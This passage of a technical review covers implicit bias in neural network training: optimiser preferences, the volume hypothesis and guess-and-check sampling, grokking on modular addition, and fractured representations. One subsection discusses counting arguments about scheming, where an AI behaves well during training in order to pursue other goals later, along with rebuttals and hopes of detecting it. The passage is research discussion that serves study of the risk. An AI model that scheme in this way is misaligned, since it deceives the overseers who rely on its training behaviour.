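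The theorem for Adam omits the corresponding constant, which by the same reasoning would eventually matter in practice. It is unclear how often either limit matters, because real training may stop long before the direction of the weights settles.

Optimisers also differ in how curvature affects their speed. The central flow for plain gradient descent shows that avoiding sharp regions makes the loss fall more slowly. RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, adapts its step sizes to the curvature, so it can take larger steps where the loss is flatter. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed the curvature penalty from RMSProp's central flow, the path entered sharper regions and the loss fell more slowly. Steering towards flatter regions can therefore speed up training even if it doesn't improve accuracy on new data.

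There is still little evidence that these preferences shape large language models. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies Muon in language models with 22 and 130 million weights, which are small by current standards. Cai and colleagues studied larger models, but they measured the stability of training with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and did not compare the functions that different optimisers produce. Such a study would have to compare models with the same training loss, because an optimiser that just trains faster can also produce a better model in the same number of steps.

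## Whether the optimiser or the architecture supplies good solutions

Theorists attribute preferences for small norm, wide margin, low rank and low sharpness to the way gradient methods move through weight space. Such a preference explains good predictions only if weights that fit the training data perfectly, but were chosen without that preference, would predict worse. According to the volume hypothesis, they would not predict worse, because weights that generalise well make up most of the volume of weights that fit the training data, so almost any search would find them.

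Measuring volume requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over weights, usually the one used to draw the random starting weights. Guess and check draws complete sets of weights from the prior, with no gradient steps, until one classifies every training example correctly, so it samples fairly from the weights that fit. If SGD, training the same architecture on the same data, does better on new data than guess and check, the difference comes from the optimiser. The architecture and the prior account for any improvement of guess and check over chance.

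### Why simple functions fill more of weight space

Random weights produce some functions far more often than others. The single ReLU unit from an earlier section outputs zero for every input between 0 and 1 in 3/8 of all draws. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews the evidence that larger networks behave similarly. Pérez and colleagues (2019) found that the probability of drawing a function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's description. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found a similar decay, and showed that networks generalise worse when a change of regime weakens the bias towards functions with short descriptions.

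Redundancy is one cause. Suppose every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and a network has 10 inputs and one layer of 100 hidden units. Each unit has 10 input weights, an offset and an output weight, so the network has 1,200 weights. If a function needs only three units, it is enough to fix their 36 weights and set the other 97 output weights to zero. The remaining 1,067 weights can take any value, so at least one in 3¹³³ random draws of the weights computes the function. A function that needs all 100 units may allow no freedom except reordering them, in which case about one draw in 3⁸⁶⁹ computes it.

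This difference matters for generalisation. Let p be the probability that a draw computes the true function. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The true function always fits. Guess and check therefore returns such a bad function with probability at most

e^(−εn) / p,

which is below δ once n exceeds (log 1/p + log 1/δ)/ε. With p = 3⁻¹³³ and both ε and δ at 0.05, about 3,000 examples are enough. Treating all 3¹²⁰⁰ weight settings as equally plausible would raise the number to about 26,000. Pakman and colleagues credit Berchenko and Buzaglo and colleagues, both in 2024, with making this link between redundancy and guess and check explicit.

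The argument breaks down for continuous weights, because a random draw never sets an output weight to exactly zero. Madhow and Wang repair it by letting every weight vary within a small neighbourhood and bounding the effect on the function. Suppose a ReLU network of width w and depth d closely matches the target. A random network of width W and depth D that fits n clean examples then misses the target, by more than a chosen tolerance, on a fraction of new inputs of order

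wdWD / n,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The large network has about W²D weights, so the bound replaces one factor of W with the much smaller wd.

Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels. In their proof, they add units to the small network that produce a narrow spike at each mislabelled point, and count the large networks that behave in nearly the same way. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and the network is deep enough, the bound is of order Wε, where W is the network's width. At a width of 1,000, the bound is uninformative unless far fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

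Pakman and colleagues object to treating volume as the basic explanation. Whether a set of weights generalises well depends on the true function, which the training data alone do not determine. They regard the bias towards simple functions as more fundamental, because it belongs to the architecture and the prior. On this view, good solutions have a large volume when the true function is simple.

### The dispute over guess and check

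If SGD chose among perfect fits in proportion to their volume, the bias towards simple functions would settle whether the optimiser or the architecture supplies good solutions. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD roughly does this, but Pakman and colleagues note that Mingard's approximation relies on strong assumptions such as infinite width. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the idea on finite networks by training them with several gradient-free methods, including guess and check. With few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

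Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement to the starting weights. For each method, they collected 2,000 versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, that correctly classified 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiments, the SGD networks averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images, and the guess-and-check networks averaged 82.8 per cent. With Kaiming initialisation, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3 per cent.

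Large starting weights make the network's outputs large, and the logistic loss is almost flat for examples the network already classifies correctly by a wide score difference. SGD therefore nearly stops training the network while the decision boundary is still close to the examples. Guess and check does not have this problem, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive number leaves every classification unchanged.

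Peleg and Hein also started SGD from weights found by guess and check, which samples weights at random until they fit the training data. These networks already classified the training images perfectly, but further training improved their accuracy on new images in almost every case. At this sample size, SGD therefore moves to solutions that generalise better than typical perfect fits. Random sampling still accounts for roughly 33 of the 46 percentage points by which well-initialised SGD beats chance (about 50 per cent), so the architecture also contributes a good deal.

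Peleg and Hein varied the width and depth of LeNet, a multilayer perceptron and a small residual network, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wider networks trained with SGD had larger margins and predicted better. Width hardly affected the results of guess and check or the probability that a random draw fits the data. Greater depth made the results of guess and check worse, while those of SGD got worse or stayed the same. They attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

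Chiang and colleagues reported that width helps guess and check. They compared networks with similar training loss, after dividing the outputs by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Peleg and Hein argue that this product is a poor basis for comparing different widths. When they instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output changes with the input, the same kind of comparison gave the opposite trend. In their main results, they avoid choosing a divisor by averaging over all networks that fit the training data.

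All these experiments used at most 32 training examples. If random networks assigned each example one of two labels by coin flip, finding one that fit all 32 examples would take about 4.3 billion draws, and each further example would double that number.

### A proof for matrix factorisation

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved how guess and check behaves in matrix factorisation, which avoided the computation that sampling requires. As before, a product of weight matrices has to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited set of measurements. The product has d factors with inner width k, possibly with a nonlinear function between them. Test error counts only errors in directions that the training data leave undetermined.

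A 2 × 2 matrix with three known entries, all equal to 1, shows why width matters. If the matrix has rank one, the missing entry must also be 1. In a product of two random matrices, each entry is a sum of k random terms, where k is the width. As k grows, the central limit theorem makes the entries jointly Gaussian, and since they are also uncorrelated, they become independent. The three known entries then carry no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues prove that, for any set of measurements, guess and check becomes no better as k grows than a single random draw that ignores the training data.

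The theorem requires the prior to draw weights independently from a distribution symmetric about zero and scaled to the width. It also requires an activation with σ(−u) = −σ(u), such as a linear function or tanh. This excludes ReLU, because its outputs are never negative and entries in the same row of the product therefore stay correlated. If the prior is Gaussian, the advantage over chance is at most of order 1/√k. For two-layer linear networks with suitable measurements and tiny starting weights, an existing theorem guarantees that gradient descent recovers the matrix with high probability at large width. In these cases the optimiser is necessary for good generalisation.

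Depth has the opposite effect. A long product of random square matrices is close to rank one, because repeated multiplication stretches some directions much more than others. For 2 × 2 matrices with independent standard Gaussian entries, the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger halves with each extra factor, as a geometric average over many factors. If the target also has rank one, most deep products that fit the measurements are close to it. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a poor result under guess and check falls at least as fast as 1/d.

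This second theorem assumes linear activations, a target of rank one and norm one, and measurements that nearly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. The prior on the weights is Gaussian, and the product of the weight matrices is rescaled to norm one. Depth helps because the prior puts more weight on low-rank matrices as layers are added, and the target is low-rank. In experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth. The same happened with leaky ReLU units, which neither theorem covers.

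The width theorem is consistent with Madhow and Wang's bound, which grows with W and becomes useless when the width increases while the data stay fixed. The theorem also fixes in advance how closely a draw must fit, so it does not rule out good results under a tolerance that tightens as the network widens.

### Counting networks by their accuracy

If randomly drawn networks guessed labels at random, it would take about 10⁶⁰⁰ draws to find one that fit 600 training examples with ten classes. Pakman and colleagues handled a problem of this size with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics that estimates how many states of a system share some property. For networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1, they estimated g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

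The algorithm takes a random walk through weight space. Each step proposes flipping a few weights, typically three to nine, which changes the accuracies from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′). The walk accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)),

using the current estimates of g. It then multiplies the estimate for the pair where it ends up by a factor f greater than 1. Suppose the estimates imply a thousand times as many networks at 60 per cent test accuracy as at 70. The walk then accepts a proposed move from 70 to 60 only once in a thousand times. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and continues, until f is almost exactly 1. The final estimates give the relative numbers of networks, even for kinds so rare that random draws would never find them.

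Pakman and colleagues ran several such walks in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy, because a single walk would take too long. The largest runs took almost four weeks. They then compared the test accuracy that gradient training reached with the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training data. For their base network, which has 75,958 weights, the test accuracies on MNIST, in percent, were as follows.

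| Training examples | Random sampling | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 | 6.7 |

With more data, test accuracy also varied less among networks that fit the training data perfectly. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture increasingly determines the result as the amount of data grows.

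However, gradient training always led random sampling by at least five percentage points across three architectures and two data sets. The lead also did not shrink in every case. For a deeper network on MNIST, SGD's lead rose from 6.5 points at 300 examples to 7.1 at 600, and the lead of full-batch gradient descent rose from 8.3 to 12.6.

The evidence that gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more examples is weaker than it appears from accuracy alone, because a gap in accuracy tends to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

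Binary weights are another limitation. Gradient descent needs weights that can change by small amounts, so Pakman and colleagues trained with BinaryConnect, which updates continuous weights but uses only their signs in the network. Their figures compare random binary networks with networks trained this way, and ordinary SGD on continuous weights could have a larger or smaller lead over random networks.

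Other density measurements favour the volume hypothesis more strongly. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used 40 points from two interleaved spirals and networks with three or four hidden layers of six or eight units. Networks trained with Adam classified 71 to 78 per cent of new points correctly. Typical networks with the same training loss classified 83 to 87 per cent correctly, so Adam found worse solutions than random sampling at that loss would have.

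Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to larger problems with continuous weights in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, using simulated molecular dynamics. They found that typical solutions with low training loss generally matched or outperformed those from SGD, though Pakman and colleagues point out that in one example the advantage disappeared in wide enough networks. The version published in 2026 also describes a larger advantage in narrower networks. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) reports an even larger advantage in problems where networks fit the training data long before they generalise.

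Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains why these results differ from Peleg and Hein's, since Yang and colleagues used far more examples. The number of examples cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang had only 40. But 40 points cover a two-dimensional spiral much better than 30 images cover ten classes of digits, so the difference may depend on how much the data leave undetermined.

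The studies also disagree about width. As networks widened, typical solutions got worse on Zhang's spirals and in matrix factorisation, stayed about the same in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and improved slightly in Pakman and colleagues' binary networks. Each study used its own prior, architecture and task, so "typical" means something different in each.

### Volume around a trained network

For language models, researchers can estimate only the volume near weights that training has already found. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) change the trained weights in random directions until the network's predictions differ from the originals by a set amount, then compute a volume from the distances. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate the probability of drawing a network with nearly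 the same behaviour at one in 10^360,000,000. Guess and check therefore could not find such a network in practice, even if the volume hypothesis is true.

These estimates are very uncertain. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a region that extends one per cent further in every direction has about 10^14,700 times the volume. A few directions in which the region extends unusually far can account for almost all of its volume, and random sampling usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling more often in directions that appear flat from Adam's record of past slopes. This makes the estimates larger and more accurate, but Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close they are to the true volumes.

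They tested whether volume is related to generalisation by training two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one of them "poisoned" with an extra loss term that encouraged errors on a separate set of images. Both networks ended with low training loss, but the poisoned one generalised worse and had the smaller volume around it. Its volume had been larger than the other network's for much of the run, and became smaller at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's errors on ordinary new images and on the separate set began to diverge.

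This result fits the volume hypothesis, but it does not test whether training selects regions in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose think the strict version, in which training draws weights from a Bayesian posterior (the prior reweighted by how well the weights fit), is probably false. For example, the two distributions differ for a quadratic loss with curvatures 1 and 10 when the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. After one unit of time, gradient flow reduces the standard deviations to 0.37 and 0.00005, while those of the Bayesian posterior are 0.71 and 0.30. Scherlis and Belrose prefer a weaker version, in which volume determines how often training ends in one low-loss region rather than another, but not where it ends within the region.

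### Counting arguments about scheming

Writers on AI alignment have used a similar idea to estimate the risk of scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. *Scheming AIs* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) examines the argument that training seems more likely to produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers with high reward. According to this argument, a system that behaves well because it wants what training rewards needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since many such goals give it a reason to perform well in training. Carlsmith gives some weight to a loose form of the argument but does not assume that training picks goals uniformly.

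Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Of all the ways to label 100 new images, fewer than one in a billion are right on 80 or more. Yet in Peleg and Hein's experiment, random networks that fitted just 16 training images were right on 83 per cent of new ones, on average. Counting the functions of each kind is therefore a very poor way to predict what even guess and check will find, let alone SGD.

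Defenders of the argument can reply that one should count weight settings instead of functions. A schemer with a simple goal and a general ability to work out how to achieve it might take many fewer weights to specify than a system with a detailed account of what people want. But a schemer also has to represent its training situation and reason about when to hide its goal, which takes up weights too. Both points depend on how much weight space each kind of system occupies, which nobody has measured. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but their experiments cover only ordinary prediction tasks. Even a reliable estimate would not be enough to predict the outcome of training if SGD favours atypical solutions, as it did in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

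## Modular arithmetic, where training finds a general rule

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers have worked out the rule that a trained network computes. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. The whole task is a table with p² entries, and researchers train a network on part of the table and test it on the rest. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 follows 4.

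### Accuracy that arrives late

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, they trained on half the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy was close to perfect on the training pairs within 1,000 steps, but it barely rose above chance on the held-out pairs for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to get close to perfect there. They called this late generalisation grokking.

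The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues also studied a related task, combining permutations of five objects. When they trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point they removed from training raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, accuracy on training and held-out pairs tended to rise together.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined a simpler case in detail. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They used all the training pairs at every step and the AdamW optimiser with a weight decay of 1. The network had memorised the training pairs by about step 1,400 and answered almost all the others correctly soon after step 10,000.

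### Addition by rotation

The trained network represents each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency, which determines how far round the circle each step from a to a + 1 goes. The middle layers add the two angles through the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

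The last layer then scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over several frequencies w. Each term is highest when c is the correct sum.

For example, in 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each unit is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 has coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22, 0.97) for the sum, which is the point for 2, the correct answer. The table shows the scores for all possible answers and three frequencies.

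| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Using several frequencies matters more when p is large. With p = 113 and one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the next-highest answer scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal strength, the correct answer would score 5 and the next-highest about 2.6.

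Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the network's computation to test whether it relies on this method, since periodic patterns in the weights do not prove that it does. When they deleted all but the five frequencies from the output scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of those five frequencies, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Networks from four other random starts used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

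They then looked for the method earlier in training. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the loss on both training and held-out pairs stayed flat. But the training loss computed without the five frequencies gradually rose, so the network was already relying less on memorisation. Accuracy on held-out pairs jumped only after step 9,400, when training removed the remaining memorised answers that interfered with the general method.

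### Why the general rule displaces memorisation

The leading explanation is that the general rule produces equally good outputs on the training pairs with smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes two families of circuits (groups of weights that work together), one that memorises and one that generalises, and hypothesises that only these two affect the loss in modular addition. Once the network fits its data, weight decay favours the circuit that can produce the same outputs with smaller weights.

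A simplified model shows why this takes time. Suppose each circuit has two equal weights u and adds e·u² to the correct answer's lead over the other answers, with e = 1 for the memorising circuit and e = 2 for the general one. Let s be the rate at which the loss falls as the lead grows, and λ the strength of weight decay. Under gradient flow, u grows at the relative rate es − λ. If the memorising circuit starts much larger, it fits the data first, and s falls until that circuit stops growing, at s = λ. The general circuit then grows at the relative rate 2λ − λ = λ, so it takes about 6.9/λ units of time to grow a thousandfold. As it adds more to the lead, s drops below λ and the memorising circuit shrinks towards zero.

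The model predicts a delay inversely proportional to λ. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports roughly consistent results for transformers that learned modular addition and multiplication together.

| Weight decay λ | Steps to 90 per cent accuracy on held-out sums | λ × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
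| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
| 0 | Never | – |

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. When the weight decay λ is very small, gradient flow first follows the path it would take without weight decay and reaches a set of stationary points of the loss. After a time of order 1/λ, it drifts slowly along that set towards smaller weights. The theorem assumes that training without weight decay converges, so it does not strictly cover cross-entropy loss on data the network can classify perfectly, because the weights then grow without bound.

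*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) simulates the slow drift in isolation, keeping the training loss at exactly zero and approximating the motion that shrinks the weights. On modular addition, the network still began to generalise after about 1,000 steps, and the circular representations appeared.

The effect of training set size also fits this explanation. Memorising more pairs takes more or larger weights, while the general rule needs the same weights however many pairs it covers. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 60 per cent or more of the table modulo 113 generalised immediately, while those trained on 10 or 20 per cent did not generalise within 40,000 steps. Modulo 53, where the table has only 2,809 entries, networks generalised with a weight decay of 5 but not with a weight decay of 1.

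### Training without weight decay

Because weight decay is explicit regularisation, the standard grokking runs do not show that local steps on the training loss alone would find the general rule. Training without weight decay often fails to find it. Without it, Nanda and colleagues' network did not generalise, and the general circuit apparently never formed. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), none of five runs without weight decay generalised modulo 31 within 15,000 passes through the data, while every run with moderate weight decay did. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) used 80 per cent of the table for addition modulo 10 as training data. Two of ten runs generalised without weight decay, nine of ten at a strength of 0.1, and none at 1.0, where the penalty prevented any learning.

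But Power and colleagues' best-known run used no weight decay. It showed little sign of generalising before step 100,000, so some of the runs that failed elsewhere may just have been stopped too soon. This is consistent with the simplified model. At λ = 0 the general circuit still gains on the memorising one, but s shrinks towards zero as the fit improves, so progress becomes extremely slow, as in the logarithmic approach to the widest margin.

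Rounding errors can stop even that progress. With 32-bit numbers and two possible answers, the computed loss is exactly zero once the correct answer's score leads by 17, because 1 + e^(−17) rounds to 1. The part of the gradient that raises the correct score then vanishes. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that weight decay helps mainly by preventing such errors and by stopping the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its scores. It also cites an earlier report of grokking with squared error and no regularisation.

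When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, all three runs generalised at rates of 0.2 and 0.5. No run generalised with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. They suggest that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few units, whereas the trigonometric method spreads it over many.

A network trained without weight decay can find a general solution and later lose it. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a multilayer perceptron trained this way generalised late, then lost its accuracy on new data as training continued. With a small weight decay, its accuracy stayed stable.

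*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* challenges the idea that shrinking weights are the whole explanation. It treats the training loss as the energy of a physical system, and compares memorisation to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a disordered glass, and generalisation to the slow relaxation of that glass into a more stable state. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises evidence that generalising solutions occupy far more of weight space than memorising ones, and that AdamW stays in the smaller region for a long time even though nothing blocks the path to the larger one. If these volume estimates are right, the volume hypothesis predicts where training ends on this task, but not how long it takes.

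The glass study also introduces an optimiser, WanD, that almost eliminates the delay without limiting the size of the weights. Its solutions generalise despite having large weights, so small weights are not necessary for generalisation. Weight decay is still the best-supported cause of the late change in standard AdamW runs.

### Clocks, pizzas and competing frequencies

The trigonometric method multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call it the clock algorithm. When they trained a one-layer transformer with constant attention on addition modulo 59, they found a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm. This network averages the points for a and b. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of that line depends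 only on a + b. Each answer c then receives the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Computing this score requires absolute values instead of products, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The method is weak when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the first factor is then small. Modulo 7 with k = 1, this factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, although both sums are 2. A second frequency, k = 2, compensates because its factor for 6 + 3 is 0.90.

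Zhong and colleagues isolated three circles in the constant-attention network. For each circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. They then varied the strength of attention between constant and normal. Networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza formula to the clock formula as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. The architecture therefore helps determine which rule training finds, even when both rules give perfect accuracy.

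Many networks fit neither description. Among one-layer transformers that answered every held-out pair correctly, only 34 per cent had circular representations, and the share was 6 to 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues used a strict test for circles and did not work out what the other networks compute. Nanda and colleagues, who used standard attention, found a version of the trigonometric method in every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised.

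Whether clocks and pizzas count as different rules also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information. Each group of units gives higher scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the one these sets share.

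The random starting weights influence which frequencies the network uses. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on addition modulo 59, where 29 frequencies are possible. All 29 were faintly present at the start, but only three to five survived training. The correlation between a frequency's strength in the starting weights and its survival rate was 0.85. When Ding and colleagues made one frequency much stronger than the others before training, it survived almost every time. The network could not solve the task with a single frequency, but three were enough for almost zero loss.

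*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives this competition from gradient flow. It analyses a two-layer network with squared activations, small random starting weights and the whole table as training data. Each hidden unit starts as a mixture of all frequencies, which at first grow independently. A frequency grows fastest if it starts strong and its phase (the position of its peaks) in the output weights is close to twice its phase in the input weights. Once the phases match, a frequency of size x grows roughly in proportion to x², so when one frequency has grown from 0.010 to 1, a rival that started at 0.008 has reached only about 0.04. Each unit ends up with a single dominant frequency, and the unwanted terms largely cancel across many units with different phases.

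This part of the solution comes from the gradient steps and the small initial weights, without help from weight decay. But the derivation uses the whole table, so it explains the form of the rule and not how training finds it from a sample. When He and colleagues held out a quarter of the pairs, the frequencies competed in the same way, but training first produced a mixture of frequencies that fitted only the training pairs and the same pairs in reverse order, such as 4 + 5 for 5 + 4. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that a derivation in terms of frequencies assumes they are the right description, and instead traces their emergence to statistics of the training data.

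### Beyond small tables

Late generalisation also occurs outside transformers and modular arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, controlled the size of the weights to induce it on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating model also used the trigonometric rule to add numbers shown as pictures.

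However, late generalisation alone does not imply that a network has found an exact rule. Modular addition has an exact rule that covers every input, and a small network can represent it. Photographs and ordinary text have no known rule of this kind.

Training also repeats the same few thousand examples thousands of times, unlike language-model pretraining. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers with new random examples at every step, training and test loss fell together. Grokking appeared only when they restricted training to 700 fixed examples.

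Training does not always find the rule, even when the table is small and follows it exactly. Power and colleagues' networks did not generalise on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the 100,000-step limit, even with 95 per cent of the table as training data.

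## Evidence that trained networks hold a patchwork of partial rules

A network that has learned modular addition uses one method for every pair of numbers. Other trained networks answer almost every input correctly but seem to rely on separate mechanisms that each cover only some inputs. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two kinds of network, so researchers examine the hidden units, change the weights, or give the network a new task that depends on the same rule.

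### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. A similar picture can show how strongly any hidden unit responds at each position.

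One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm produced variants by changing weights and adding units. The site set no target. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered network that computes the same function. They then gave that architecture new random weights and trained it with SGD to reproduce the skull.

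The two pictures look identical, but the hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The SGD network has no such symmetry before its output layer, and its hidden units produce irregular patches with fine detail that bears little resemblance to a skull.

In a weight sweep, the researcher varies one weight while keeping the others fixed, and redraws the picture at each value. Varying one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and varying another makes the skull wink. Sweeps of the SGD network distort the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues picked sweeps that show each network at its best. They say these are broadly representative, and they published all the others.

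The evolved network's organisation is called unified and factored because it represents each regularity once and reuses it, and controls independent features separately. A fractured entangled representation handles the same regularity in several disconnected pieces, and changing one feature disturbs others. According to the paper's hypothesis, training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, including in large models.

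### Objections to the skull experiment

The SGD network saw every pixel during training, so a shared rule for both halves of the face could not have improved its final loss. The experiment therefore shows that a network can produce perfect output despite internal disorder, but not that such disorder is common in networks that must generalise from incomplete data. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images and in networks with only ReLU units, but all of these networks are tiny and each draws a single picture.

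The SGD network might also have orderly features spread across many units, which pictures of single units would not reveal. Kumar and colleagues looked for such features with principal component analysis and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The SGD network still looked disordered, and the evolved network still changed in meaningful ways.

Human selection is a more serious problem for the comparison. Visitors kept breeding from pictures whose variants interested them, which may have favoured networks in which small weight changes produce sensible variations. Training with SGD involved no such selection. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding with AI models that process images and text in place of the visitors. In one of the resulting networks, which drew a skull, weight changes had fairly smooth effects and mostly left a recognisable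 skull, but no weight neatly controlled the mouth or eyes. A less fractured network can therefore arise without human judges, though the AI models still selected among variants.

The two networks also have different histories. The evolved one grew from smaller networks that drew other pictures, whereas SGD started from random weights with a fixed target, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of gradient steps. Kumar and colleagues do not claim it does. They expect evolution towards a single fixed target to cause similar disorder, and suggest SGD might avoid it if used differently.

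A network's wiring also affects how organised its features become. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's sparse connections, drew new values for the other weights and trained with Adam. Some runs developed partly organised features, many of them symmetric. A pruning method that removes near-duplicate units also made a densely connected network more orderly as it cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343. To score a network, Do and colleagues count the weights that a model can change while an AI judge still recognises the object. A weakness of this score is that it also counts weights that barely affect the picture.

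Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the internal difference matters in practice. They built networks by hand that compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and compared them with networks that had learned it by SGD. They then trained both kinds on positive x only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times. The hand-built networks kept the original function on negative x much better, but only when the slope changed in small stages. They had no advantage when the new target was a sawtooth, which does not share the symmetry of |x|.

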